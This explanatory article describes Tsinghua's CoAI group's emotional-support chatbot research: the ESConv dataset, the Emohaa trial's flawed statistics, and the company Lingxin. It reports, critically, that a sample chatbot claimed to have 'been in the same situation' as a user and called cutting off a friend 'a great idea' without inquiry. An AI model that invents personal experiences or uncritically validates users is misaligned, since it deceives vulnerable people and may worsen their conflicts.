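# Emotional support chatbots from Tsinghua's CoAI group: the ESConv dataset, the Emohaa trial and the company Lingxin

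## The research group and its company, Lingxin

The Conversational AI (CoAI) group is part of the computer science department at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Huang Minlie, who publishes as Minlie Huang, leads it. The group builds dialogue systems, which are programs that converse with people, and since 2017 some of its best-known work has been on conversations about feelings. In 2021 it published ESConv, a dataset of conversations in which one person helps another through a problem. It later used that data for Emohaa, a Chinese mental-health chatbot that it tested in a randomised trial. Huang also co-founded Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology (聆心智能), or Lingxin, in 2021. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, reportedly bought Lingxin in 2023.

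### The Emotional Chatting Machine

Chatbots of the mid-2010s learned to reply from large collections of social-media posts and the comments under them. Their replies could be on topic but emotionally inappropriate. In one example, a user complains of the worst day ever after traffic made them late, and a standard model replies that they were late. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Chatting Machine*, built a model that takes the user's message and an emotion for the reply to express. The options are anger, disgust, happiness, liking, sadness and "other". Given the same complaint, the Emotional Chatting Machine (ECM) offers support when set to liking and complains about the traffic when set to anger.

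ECM writes a reply one word at a time, and three additions steer its choice of words. The first is a learned list of numbers for each emotion, which feeds into the model as it writes. The second is an internal memory of how much of the emotion remains to be expressed. After every word, the model multiplies this memory by values between 0 and 1, so that it shrinks towards zero by the end of the sentence. The third is a separate vocabulary of emotion words such as "lovely". At each step, the model computes a weight α between 0 and 1, gives emotion words a share α of the probability, and leaves 1 − α for ordinary words such as "day".

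Training ECM required millions of replies with emotion labels, and no such dataset existed. The researchers therefore trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on 23,105 hand-labelled sentences from the microblogging site Weibo. They used it to label about 4.4 million replies, and then trained ECM on those. Tsinghua University's undated research feature *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?* describes ECM as learning directly from the Weibo sentences. It also reports a claim that ECM can identify the emotions in a chat. However, the 2017 model did not determine the emotion for its own replies, which somebody had to pick in advance.

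The classifier detected the requested emotion in 77.3% of ECM's replies, against 17.9% of a standard model's. This overstates ECM's performance, because the classifier was right only 62.3% of the time on labelled sentences and ECM had learned the emotions from its labels. Three annotators scored replies to 200 posts and found the requested emotion in 42.4% of ECM's replies, against 15.2% of the standard model's. ECM conveyed happiness and liking about 70% of the time, but sadness only 31% and anger 22%. The annotators also rated the content of ECM's replies as slightly more fitting (1.30 against 1.26 out of 2) and preferred them to the standard model's in 61.4% of comparisons.

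### Emotional chatting, empathy and support

A reply can express emotion without helping the listener. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that a sad story may draw sympathy from a friend, anger from an irritable stranger and happiness from an enemy. All of these count as emotional chatting, and ECM was designed to produce whichever emotion it was set to.

An empathetic reply shows that the speaker has understood the other person's feelings. Emotional support also aims to lower the person's distress over the course of a conversation, by exploring the problem, comforting them and helping them act. If someone has just lost their job, "How awful" is an emotional reply, and saying that it must be frightening with the rent due is an empathetic one. A supporter would find out what worries them most and then help them work out whom to call first. The difference matters for testing because annotators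 can judge emotion or empathy in a single reply, but support succeeds only if the person ends up feeling or coping better.

Developers can also build a chatbot for such conversations in two broad ways. For a scripted chatbot, they write the messages beforehand, along with rules for which message follows which answer. A psychologist can check every line, but the program can't respond properly to anything the script doesn't cover. A generative chatbot composes each reply with a language model, which predicts likely text from patterns in its training data. It can therefore respond to almost any message, but no one can read all its replies in advance.

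Developers usually build an emotional support chatbot by fine-tuning a general language model rather than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning means continuing the model's training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Conversations like those in ESConv can serve as the examples.

Scripts suit cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a psychological treatment, because much of it consists of exercises with fixed steps. People in CBT learn to notice the thoughts that feed their distress, check those thoughts against the facts and change what they do in response. Emohaa combines the two kinds of chatbot. According to Tsinghua University, one part leads users through CBT exercises and the other offers open-ended conversation.

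### From Emohaa to AI characters

Sources differ on who founded Lingxin. The technology news site TechNode names only Huang and dates the founding to late 2021. Tsinghua University credits Huang and another Tsinghua researcher, whom it does not name. In *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型,使AI兼具“智商”与“情商*, on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, Zheng (2023) calls Zheng Shuliang a co-founder and Zhang Yijia the chief executive. These accounts could all be true, but none gives a full list of founders.

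The Tsinghua feature presents the company as a way to bring the group's chatbots to market, and in it Huang talks about making mental health support cheaper and easier to get. Lingxin took Emohaa in that direction by working with Haoxinqing (好心情), a Chinese psychology platform, on what it called the country's first AI "psychological companion digital human", an animated figure that talks with the user. *Lingxin Intelligence Completes the PreA round of Financing* (Yang, 2023) mentions the partnership but gives no date or number of users.

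The same article shows that Lingxin had ambitions beyond mental health from early on. In December 2022 it launched AI Utopia, a website where a user types a short description of a character and then chats with it. Yang calls this the company's first product and treats Emohaa as one application of Lingxin's underlying model. In February 2023 Lingxin announced a Pre-A funding round (an early round, before the larger Series A) led by SEE Fund. By then it was describing the model as "super-anthropomorphic", meaning unusually humanlike, and its stated vision was AI companions in every corner of life. It was also working on an in-car assistant with the luxury car brand Beyonca.

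In August 2023 Lingxin and Zhipu released CharacterGLM, a language model for playing characters, alongside AiU, an online community then in closed testing. AiU users create characters that remember their tastes and develop over time. The partnerships Zheng lists have little to do with psychology. Lingxin built a question-and-answer character for young children with the education company Hongen (洪恩) and supplied conversation for another firm's digital humans. For a video app, it recreated six characters from a hit drama and put them in a group chat that viewers could join. The article covers education, companionship, games and entertainment, but does not mention Emohaa or mental health.

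Lingxin still used empathy as a selling point. Zheng Shuliang told Huanqiu that the model drew on the CoAI group's years of work on empathetic dialogue. That same month, according to TechNode, Lingxin began invitation-only tests of Echo, a model for "empathy and companionship" developed with the group. It is unclear whether Echo was a separate model or another name for CharacterGLM.

### How CharacterGLM works

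The research paper on the model, *CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023), appeared in November 2023 and lists Huang under both Tsinghua and Lingxin. Its lead author, Jinfeng Zhou, is not the Hao Zhou of the ECM paper. *CharacterGLM* describes a character by a profile with two parts, attributes and behaviours. Attributes mostly determine what a character talks about, and they cover identity, interests, viewpoints, experiences, achievements, relationships and extras such as skills. Behaviours, such as catchphrases, dialect and a gentle or cold personality, determine how it talks.

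Paid workers turned each profile into a plain-language description, and Claude 2, a model from the American company Anthropic, reworded the descriptions for variety. The researchers then put each description before a dialogue involving that character and fine-tuned ChatGLM, Zhipu's chat model, on the combined text. The model learns from this to speak according to the description it is given, so a customer can create a new character by writing a new profile.

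The dialogues came from four sources:

- pairs of workers, one playing the character and the other a user or a second character;
- conversations generated by GPT-4, which workers rewrote because the Chinese was too formal;
- scenes that workers extracted from scripts and novels;
- chats between early users and a prototype, in which the users corrected replies until they were satisfied.

The characters fall into four categories: celebrities, daily life, games and videos, and "virtual love", with stock figures such as the overbearing boss. None of the categories is counselling. "Virtual love" seems at odds with Huang's comment, in the Tsinghua feature, that the group did not want users to consider its chatbots their best friends.

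For the main test, ten annotators each invented two characters and had every model play each one in a conversation of at least 20 turns. They scored the models from 1 to 5 overall and on criteria that included consistency with the character's profile, human-likeness, engagement (how well the replies held their interest) and safety (adherence to ethical standards). The table shows some of the scores from Zhou and colleagues. The numbers after CharacterGLM are billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

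| Model | Overall | Consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM-66B | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.23 | 4.99 |
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax | 4.10 | 4.18 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 4.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.23 | 3.38 | 5.00 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 3.08 | 3.73 | 3.49 | 2.92 | 4.92 |

CharacterGLM-66B, the largest version, scored highest overall, but it beat GPT-4 by only 0.06 points, based on 20 conversations per model. A second test, in which annotators compared two models' replies at every turn and chose the better one, suggests a tie. Across 24 characters, CharacterGLM-66B won 44% of its turns against GPT-4, lost 45% and tied the rest. It did clearly better in love scenes, winning 55% and losing 40%, and worse in interviews, winning 35% and losing 43%. These results support the abstract's claim that the model outperforms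 "the GPT series" only for GPT-3.5, by a few points, and for GPT-4 in love scenes. The researchers released only the smallest version for download, and it scored below GPT-3.5.

Nearly every model scored close to 5 on safety, so the criterion barely separated them. The conversations were also not a hard test of safety, because the annotators were trying out characters they had invented and had not been recruited for being in distress. According to the paper's introduction, language models are still bad at providing effective emotional support. The evaluation did not measure whether anyone felt better after a conversation, and high engagement scores don't show whether they did.

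### Lingxin under Zhipu

On 22 September 2023 the Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that Zhipu had acquired Lingxin in full. According to TechNode's account of the report, Zhipu already held a stake because it had invested in Lingxin's first funding round in 2021 and its Pre-A round in 2023. An unnamed industry insider put Lingxin's valuation at hundreds of millions of yuan (100 million yuan was then roughly $14 million). The companies did not provide the valuation or the terms of the deal.

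Later records support the change of ownership. In January 2025 the US government added Lingxin and Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the companies named (Federal Register, 2025). The government said the companies' AI work advanced China's military modernisation. According to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*, the US listed ten Zhipu entities together, and Zhipu replied that the listing would not significantly affect its business. Report.az's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion*, published at the time, describes Lingxin as a Zhipu subsidiary that develops AI companions. The company database EMIS still showed Lingxin as wholly owned by Zhipu in mid-2026.

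Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its filings add little about Lingxin. The company history in the prospectus (unofficial English translation by saranormous, 2025) lists the investors in each of Zhipu's funding rounds but gives no price or terms for the purchase of Lingxin. It names two principal subsidiaries, both set up in 2024, and describes the rest as mainly providing services related to large models.

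The balance sheet in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* lists RMB39.4 million of goodwill. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable net assets. Some of it may come from Lingxin, but the balance sheet does not break down the total. Knowledge Atlas reported no major acquisitions or disposals in 2025. It divided its revenue of RMB724.3 million among its developer platform, AI agents for businesses, models for businesses, and a small amount from technical services. It did not list revenue from companionship or mental health separately, and its business review does not mention Emohaa or AiU. It is unknown whether either still operates.

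## How ESConv was built and what it showed

ESConv came from the CoAI group and researchers at the University of California, Davis, and Columbia University. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) defined emotional support conversation as a task for computers and wrote a framework for doing it. They then paid crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, to hold the conversations in the dataset.

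### The task and the framework

A help-seeker starts with a negative emotion, a level of distress from 1 to 5 and a problem behind it. The supporter, human or machine, knows none of this and has to find it out by talking. The conversation succeeds if the person's distress is lower at the end. Liu and colleagues also gave a looser test, in which the supporter has to identify the problem, comfort the person and offer suggestions. A supporter could pass that test and still leave someone as upset as before. They modelled the task on the support that friends, relatives and peers give each other, rather than on professional counselling.

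The framework adapts the psychologist Clara Hill's Helping Skills Theory, which has three stages. In exploration, the helper gets the person to describe the problem. In insight, the helper leads them to understand themselves better, and in action they work out what to do.

Liu and colleagues replaced insight with comforting, which means showing empathy and understanding. They judged insight too difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters because it usually requires the helper to reinterpret the other person's behaviour and feelings. For a similar reason, they left out what Hill calls "challenging", which means pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the person hasn't noticed or doesn't want to change. Leaving it out is sensible for amateurs, but it leaves no strategy for disagreeing with the help-seeker.

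The framework has seven support strategies and an "others" label. The table shows one supporter's side of an invented conversation with a student who has failed her driving test for the third time and can't face telling her parents. It also gives each strategy's share of supporters' messages in ESConv.

| Strategy | Supporter's message | Share in ESConv |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What happened during the test? | 20.9% |
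| Restatement or paraphrasing | So it was going well until you had to park. | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | You sound ashamed as well as disappointed. | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | I failed twice, and I dreaded telling my dad. | 9.4% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | You kept trying after two failures, and that takes persistence. | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Could you tell one of your parents first? | 15.6% |
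| Information | Lots of people need several attempts. | 6.1% |
| Others | Good luck, and thanks for talking to me. | 18.1% |

In practice, supporters in ESConv mostly asked questions early and made suggestions later, but offered comfort at a fairly steady rate throughout.

### Collecting the conversations

Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 (7.8%) passed the training. The training had eleven lessons, one for each stage and strategy label, and each lesson paired a conversation excerpt with a quiz question.

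Before a conversation, the help-seeker chose one of five problems and one of seven emotions, rated the emotion's intensity and described the situation. In 75.2% of conversations, the help-seeker said the situation was current. The supporter had to choose a strategy before writing each message, so the strategy labels record what the supporter was trying to do. After every two supporter messages, the help-seeker rated their helpfulness out of five. The average rose from 4.03 in the first part of the conversation to 4.44 in the last. At the end, the help-seeker rated the emotion's intensity again, along with the supporter's understanding and relevance.

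This produced 2,472 conversations. Liu and colleagues removed those that the help-seeker hadn't finished and those with fewer than 16 messages, which left 1,342. They then applied automatic rules. The help-seeker's messages had to average at least six words, and the conversation had to meet at least three of these four conditions:

- the help-seeker's distress fell by at least one point;
- the help-seeker rated the supporter's understanding at least 3 out of 5;
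- the help-seeker rated the supporter's relevance at least 4 out of 5;
- the supporter's messages averaged at least eight words.

The final dataset has 1,053 conversations, or 43% of those collected. They average 29.8 messages and 22.6 minutes. The most common problem is ongoing depression (29%), followed by job crises, breakups, trouble with friends and academic pressure.

Later papers usually describe ESConv as having 1,300 conversations, because the group later collected more. The notes in CoAI Group's *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021), the online repository for the data and code, mention a second collection with new topics. By the repository's counts, 152 of the 247 extra conversations concern the original five problems. The other 95 cover seven new ones, with only two conversations about school bullying. The repository restricts the data to academic research, and the dataset's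 page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, carries a non-commercial licence.

### What the fall in distress means

Average distress fell from 4.04 before the conversations to 2.14 after them. This drop isn't enough to show that the support was effective, although Liu and colleagues interpreted it that way.

The main problem is selection, because ESConv's filter favoured conversations after which people reported feeling better. If half of all conversations lowered distress by two points and the other half did nothing, the average fall would be one point, but excluding the second half would raise it to two. ESConv's filter was milder than this, since a conversation could pass without the one-point fall if it met the other three conditions. The earlier cut probably introduced a similar bias, because someone who abandons a conversation is less likely to have found it helpful.

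Liu and colleagues reviewed the 130 conversations that qualified without the one-point fall and decided that most of these help-seekers had misread the scale, giving high scores for feeling good. They revised the scores in 92% of these conversations, using the help-seekers' other feedback as a guide. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers still changed the distress scores in roughly 120 conversations, and it is unclear whether they calculated the averages before or after doing so.

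There was also no comparison group. Some people would have calmed down anyway over 23 minutes, or after writing about the problem alone. Others may have given a kind rating to a stranger who had just tried to help. The ratings are decent evidence that help-seekers liked the conversations in ESConv, but not of how much distress the supporters relieved.

### Teaching a model to choose a strategy

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small versions of two existing dialogue models, BlenderBot and DialoGPT. In training, the models saw the four messages before each reply. One version learned only to write the reply. Another, the strategy model, first predicts a token (a single symbol) that stands for one of the eight strategy labels, and then writes a reply to match. If x is the preceding conversation, s the strategy and y₁, y₂ and so on the words of the reply, the probability of a strategy and reply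 together is:

P(s, y | x) = P(s | x) × P(y₁ | x, s) × P(y₂ | x, s, y₁) × …

The first factor is the probability of choosing the strategy. Each later factor is the probability of the next word, given the conversation, the strategy and the words already written. For example, once the model has chosen "question", words like "how" and "what" become more likely.

To test it, crowdworkers chatted with two BlenderBot models and chose the better one. The table gives the strategy model's wins and losses, but not ties, in 100 conversations per pair of models.

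| Strategy model against | Exploring the problem | Comforting | Suggestions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot without fine-tuning | 65–25 | 75–20 | 72–21 | 73–20 |
| Fine-tuned model without strategies | 50–34 | 54–34 | 47–39 | 51–34 |
| Same model with random strategies | 54–37 | 47–39 | 48–27 | 56–36 |

Fine-tuning on ESConv clearly made BlenderBot more popular. The evidence that strategy labels improved it further is weaker. The 51–34 result reached only p < 0.1, and comforting was the only criterion in that row to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The overall win over random strategies also met that threshold. The random version used each strategy about as often as ESConv's supporters did, so this result suggests that it matters when each strategy is used.

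Automatic scores, however, slightly favored the version without strategies. These scores measure how closely a model's reply matches what the human supporter wrote, and the strategy model scored lower in four of six comparisons. With BlenderBot, for instance, it scored 5.35 against 5.45 on BLEU-2, which counts matching words and word pairs. When the researchers gave the model the strategy the human had used, its score rose to 6.31. The strategy labels are therefore informative, but the model often chose a different strategy from the human, which lowers the score without necessarily making the reply worse.

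Liu and colleagues reported which model people preferred in these tests, but not whether their distress fell. One of their sample chats also shows that a chatbot copying human supporters can claim experiences it never had. The user is worried about a friend who drinks, and the strategy model replies that it "was in the same situation", which a crowdworker could have said truthfully.

### Expanding ESConv with generated data

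The CoAI group translated ESConv into Chinese for Emohaa's ES-Bot and also tried to address the dataset's small size and narrow range. In *AugESC*, Zheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022) found that ESConv's vocabulary leaned towards the pandemic ("covid", "vaccine", "zoom") and crowdwork ("mturk", "survey"). They fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, on 100 ESConv conversations. They then gave it opening messages from another dataset and had it write both sides of the conversations that followed. About 65,000 of the 89,500 generated conversations passed simple filters.

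Student raters scored these conversations close to ESConv's for helpfulness (2.12 against 2.23 on a 0–3 scale) but found them less consistent. In one conversation, a person mourns a dog they had raised for 14 years, then says it was 13. The extra data still seemed useful. In 60 pairs of chats on any topic, people preferred a model trained on both datasets to one trained on ESConv alone, 58% to 28%.

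Cheng, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, made replies more personal. A separate model infers facts about the help-seeker, such as that they are studying to be a pharmacist. Crowdworkers judged 87.3% of these inferences reasonable. PAL then favours words that the facts make more likely, by scoring each possible next word as:

P(word | conversation, facts) × [P(word | conversation, facts) / P(word | conversation)]^α

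The setting α controls the strength of the effect. It is 0.75 for suggestions, which should fit the person, and 0 for questions, which should stay open. PAL beat the 2021 strategy model overall by 52% to 16%, but it was no better at exploring the problem (42% to 44%).

By 2025 the group could use a much stronger model to write the data. For *SocialSim*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn 3,229 requests for help from a Chinese mental-health dataset into detailed profiles. GPT-4 then wrote a conversation for each profile, reasoning about the person's situation, thoughts and likely actions before choosing the supporter's strategy. The team included a researcher from Lingxin, so the company's link with the group continued after its reported sale.

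Raters gave the simulated conversations 2.79 out of 3 for helpfulness and ESConv 2.16. They gave AugESC only 1.46, although Zheng and colleagues had found it nearly equal to ESConv. A model trained on the simulated data won 65 of 72 comparisons with one trained on ESConv, and lost two. Some of that margin probably comes from GPT-4's better prose, because the model trained on simulated data also scored much higher for fluency (2.85 against 1.93). It won 37 comparisons and lost 16 against a model trained on data from ChatGPT. The simulated conversations got a perfect score for safety, but Chen and colleagues had already removed sensitive topics such as suicide.

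### Favourite strategies

Large language models write more fluently than the 2021 models but tend to overuse a few strategies. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave models truncated ESConv conversations and had them choose the next strategy. GPT-4's choices matched the human supporters' most often, but it did worse at the exploration stage. *SweetieChat* (2024) describes a similar tendency to offer reassurance and suggestions before understanding the person.

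Kang and colleagues measured this by estimating each model's preference for every strategy, scaled so that the average is 1. The bias is the standard deviation of the eight preferences, so equal preferences give a score of 0. ChatGPT scored 1.38. Having it revise its own answers raised the bias to between 1.53 and 1.60, while using a separate model fine-tuned to choose the strategy reduced it to 0.36. The separate model also raised ChatGPT's accuracy, measured by an F1 score out of 100, from 13.5 to 21.1, which is still low.

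In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from CharacterGLM's, traced the bias to gaps in what models know about planning a conversation. Training with simulated users may add to the problem. In *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, Huang, Yang and colleagues tested four dialogue-planning systems trained on simulated feedback, and all four favoured a narrow set of strategies.

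### ESConv as a benchmark

A model that disagrees with ESConv isn't always wrong, because each message has only one strategy label and one human reply when several may be reasonable. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) criticised training on a single "gold-standard" reply because it doesn't teach the trade-offs between strategies. They instead trained models on better and worse options for each turn. In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues objected that existing data mix up the strategy with the content of the reply. That makes it hard to tell whether a bad reply used the wrong strategy or carried out the right one badly.

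Some models now write replies that people rate above the human ones in ESConv. In *FiSMiness*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate replies to ESConv's test conversations. The original supporters scored 3.3 for satisfaction and GPT-4o scored 3.5. A much smaller model, which the team had fine-tuned on ESConv to identify the emotion and strategy before replying, scored 3.9. Measures such as BLEU can therefore penalise a model for writing replies that people prefer.

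Researchers also disagree about what kind of data ESConv is. Cheng and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the dataset, wrote that participants made up situations and acted them out, although 75.2% had reported current experiences. Vimaleswar, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, called the conversations "real-world" and used them to train a phone app. Zhang and Ive (2025), in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, tested a therapy model on ESConv and described its supporters as simulating therapists, though they were crowdworkers trained for peer support.

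*Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 146 studies, uses research on ESConv to represent the period before large language models became dominant. The dataset is still in use, and *OdysSim* (2026) lists it among the data for models that simulate human behaviour.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reply can feel supportive while reinforcing a user's view of who is to blame, which may escalate a conflict. ESConv is vulnerable to this because help-seekers' ratings helped decide which conversations stayed in the dataset, and its framework has no strategy for challenging help-seekers. In the sample chat about the friend who drinks, the user wonders about cutting off contact for a while, and the strategy model calls it "a great idea" without asking anything about the friendship.

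## The Emohaa trial

*A chatbot for mental health support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in mainland China that tested whether Emohaa, which was partly trained on ESConv, made people feel better. People who used Emohaa for three weeks reported slightly less depression than people on a waiting list. However, nearly half the participants dropped out, and the published figures contain errors that make the size of the benefit uncertain.

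### CBT-Bot and ES-Bot

CBT-Bot is the scripted half of Emohaa. It offers thought exercises and guided writing, and users complete both by choosing from set answers or filling in parts of a diary. The thought exercises deal with automatic thoughts, the quick and often harsh interpretations that come to mind before a person has considered the facts. The user reads about someone in a difficult situation, picks a reaction, judges whether it is reasonable and rates their own confidence. CBT-Bot then shows the answer its designers consider correct and asks about the user's mood. The guided writing includes more than 20 exercises on different topics.

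ES-Bot was the generative half of Emohaa. To train it, the researchers had a student with a background in psychology translate ESConv into Chinese. Another student translated it back into English as a check, and three professionals settled the final wording. The team built ES-Bot on EVA2.0, a large Chinese dialogue model from before ChatGPT. Like the 2021 strategy model, it chose a support strategy and then wrote a reply to match. It could process only 128 words of the conversation at a time, so it couldn't use what users had told it earlier. A separate classifier checked messages for signs of suicidal thoughts.

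### Who took part and what they did

Sabour's team recruited participants through online posters that friends and colleagues shared on WeChat and Weibo. Of the 412 people who registered, 301 were eligible, meaning they were adults with a smartphone who were not in therapy and had no physical illness. The researchers randomly assigned them to CBT-Bot alone, both bots or a waiting list, with about 30 extra people on the waiting list to allow for dropout. They then excluded 38 people who had not completed the first questionnaires and 16 whose answers suggested a risk of suicide, whom they referred for professional help. This left 247 people: 72 with CBT-Bot, 70 with both bots and 105 on the waiting list. Their average age was 31, and 77% were women.

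For 21 days, both Emohaa groups had to complete at least one thought exercise and one diary entry a day. The group with both bots also had to chat with ES-Bot daily for at least five turns. Staff checked every three days and followed up with anyone who fell behind. People on the waiting list got no help during the trial but could expect a mindfulness programme afterwards.

No group used ES-Bot alone because the researchers thought its replies were not yet fluent or coherent enough for a fair comparison with CBT-Bot. The trial could therefore show only whether ES-Bot added any benefit to CBT-Bot's exercises.

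Participants filled in four questionnaires before and after the 21 days:

- the PHQ-9, nine questions about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks;
- the GAD-7, seven questions about anxiety over the same period;
- the PANAS, which asks about ten pleasant feelings (positive affect) and ten unpleasant ones (negative affect);
- the Insomnia Severity Index, seven questions about sleep problems and their effect on daily life.

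### The main results

Only 134 of the 247 participants returned the second set of questionnaires. The main analysis was intention-to-treat, so it included all 247, using the first score of anyone who didn't return the second set as their last score too. The table shows average scores before and after, and p is the probability of differences at least this large between the groups' changes if Emohaa had no effect.

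| Measure | CBT-Bot | Both bots | Waiting list | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 17.32 → 16.15 | 16.64 → 15.15 | 15.67 → 16.65 | 0.002 |
| Negative affect | 23.33 → 21.07 | 22.98 → 20.81 | 21.25 → 22.89 | 0.003 |
| Insomnia | 17.22 → 15.29 | 17.05 → 16.31 | 15.53 → 15.97 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 16.72 → 14.69 | 16.34 → 14.12 | 15.83 → 14.45 | 0.556 |
| Positive affect | 24.28 → 24.30 | 25.69 → 23.68 | 24.47 → 24.21 | about 0.21 |

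(The article gives the last p as 1.208, which is impossible. The accompanying test statistic implies about 0.21.)

Depression scores fell by 1.17 points with CBT-Bot and 1.49 with both bots, and rose by 0.98 on the waiting list. Emohaa's advantage over the waiting list was therefore 2.15 to 2.47 points on a 27-point scale. Differences between the groups explained about 5% of the variation in how depression scores changed. Anxiety fell by similar amounts in all three groups.

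At the start of the trial, the average participant was mildly depressed by the usual PHQ-9 cutoffs, although the article describes the sample as moderately depressed. Each of the nine answers is normally scored from 0 to 3, but Sabour and colleagues scored them from 1 to 4, which adds nine points to the total. The average starting score of 16.43 is therefore 7.43 on the usual scale, within the range of 5 to 9 for mild depression. Anxiety was also mild, at 9.23 after subtracting seven points from the reported 16.23. The change in scoring does not affect the differences between groups.

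The Emohaa groups also started worse than the waiting list on depression, negative affect and insomnia. These gaps fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.088, 0.061 and 0.065), but they matter because unusually high scores tend to drift back towards the average without treatment. This drift could explain much of the insomnia result, since the group with both bots began 1.5 points worse than the waiting list and still ended slightly worse. It is a less complete explanation for depression and negative affect, where both Emohaa groups finished with better scores than the waiting list.

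### Whether ES-Bot added anything

After three weeks, the two Emohaa groups did not differ significantly on any measure (p = 0.386 for depression). The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit from ES-Bot, because the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a large effect. Participants also used ES-Bot less than instructed, averaging seven conversations in 21 days.

The evidence for ES-Bot comes from a follow-up about three weeks later, when insomnia had returned to its starting level in the CBT-Bot group but had kept improving in the group with both bots (p = 0.043). Only 16 of the 72 people with CBT-Bot and 27 of the 70 with both bots answered, so the analysis used earlier scores for the other 99. Insomnia was also the only one of five measures with a significant result. If ES-Bot had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would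 be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Sabour and colleagues acknowledged that too few people had answered to conclude that ES-Bot was better. But they also wrote in the same article that free conversation "has a complementary effect" when added to scripted exercises, which the trial doesn't establish.

### Two versions that don't match

*Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Sabour, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier preprint version of the 2023 article, made stronger claims. It analysed only the 134 participants who completed the trial: 38 with CBT-Bot, 31 with both bots and 65 on the waiting list. Depression fell by 2.84 and 3.38 points in the two Emohaa groups and rose by 1.32 on the waiting list. Emohaa also had a significant effect on anxiety (p < 0.001), but not in the main analysis of the 2023 article. According to the preprint's abstract, ES-Bot further improved both depression and insomnia,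 but the preprint's comparison of the two Emohaa groups showed no significant difference in depression (p = 0.584). The 2023 article omits the claim about depression.

Counting everyone was a sensible change, but it should have produced different numbers. Someone whose first score stands in for their last has a change of exactly zero. The average change for a whole group should therefore be:

change among completers × (number of completers ÷ size of group)

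For depression in the group with both bots, this calculation gives −3.38 × 31/70 = −1.50, close to the article's −1.49. For anxiety on the waiting list, it gives −0.19 × 65/105 = −0.12, but the article reports −1.38. The 40 people who left the waiting list would have had to improve by about 3.3 points each to produce that figure, but the method counts their change as zero. Positive affect in the group with both bots should have risen by 1.46 points, but the article reports a fall of 2.01.

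So either one of the tables is wrong or the researchers did not use the method they described. Emohaa's advantage on anxiety disappeared partly because the waiting-list group appeared to improve, so with the expected figures the article might have reported an effect on anxiety.

The preprint's starting depression scores are also inconsistent. The average in the text is 8.01 under the usual scoring, equivalent to 17.01 when answers are scored from 1 to 4. The group averages in the table combine to 12.01, which matches neither. The anxiety scores do match, since the table's average is 15.16 and subtracting 7 to convert it to the usual scoring gives the 8.16 in the text. The 2023 average depression score of 16.43 is fairly close to 17.01, so the mistake is probably in the preprint's depression table.

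The 2023 article's secondary analysis of completers contains another apparent slip. It gives a test statistic of 45.04 for the difference between groups in anxiety. In the preprint, 45.04 is the statistic for the change over time across all participants, and the statistic for the difference between groups is about 12. The raw data, available from the authors on request, could settle these discrepancies.

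### Dropout, control group and conflicts of interest

The dropout rate was 46% overall, 47% with CBT-Bot, 56% with both bots and 38% on the waiting list. If people left because Emohaa wasn't helping, the results of those who finished would make it look better than it was. Reusing dropouts' earlier scores reduces this problem, but it assumes that they stayed the same after leaving, so it would hide any deterioration.

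Sabour and colleagues ran two checks on the dropouts, and neither is reassuring. They found no significant difference between dropouts and completers at the start, but the anxiety scores in the two versions imply that dropouts began about 2.3 points more anxious, a clearly significant gap in a sample this size. They also tested whether the data were missing completely at random, meaning that dropping out was unrelated to participants' scores or other characteristics. The result, p < 0.001, is evidence that the loss was not random, but they read it as showing that it was.

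The trial had no active control group, such as people keeping an ordinary diary or chatting with a general-purpose bot. Emohaa users had a daily routine and staff who noticed when they skipped it, while people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. Either difference could affect how people rate their own mood, so part of the benefit may come from the attention and routine rather than from Emohaa's exercises or replies.

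The article discloses that four of its eight authors, including Huang, worked for Lingxin. Two of the four helped design the study and collect the data, and another helped create and supervise the bots. Wen Zhang of Beijing Normal University, who was not one of the four, did the statistical analysis. Lingxin had an interest in a favourable result, though its involvement doesn't invalidate the findings.

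The researchers acknowledged some of these limitations. They wrote that the trial was too small and short for its results to generalise to the public, and that recruiting through friends and colleagues may have skewed the sample, including towards women. They also had no follow-up data for the waiting-list group, and accepted that compulsory daily use would be impractical outside a trial.

### What users thought of it

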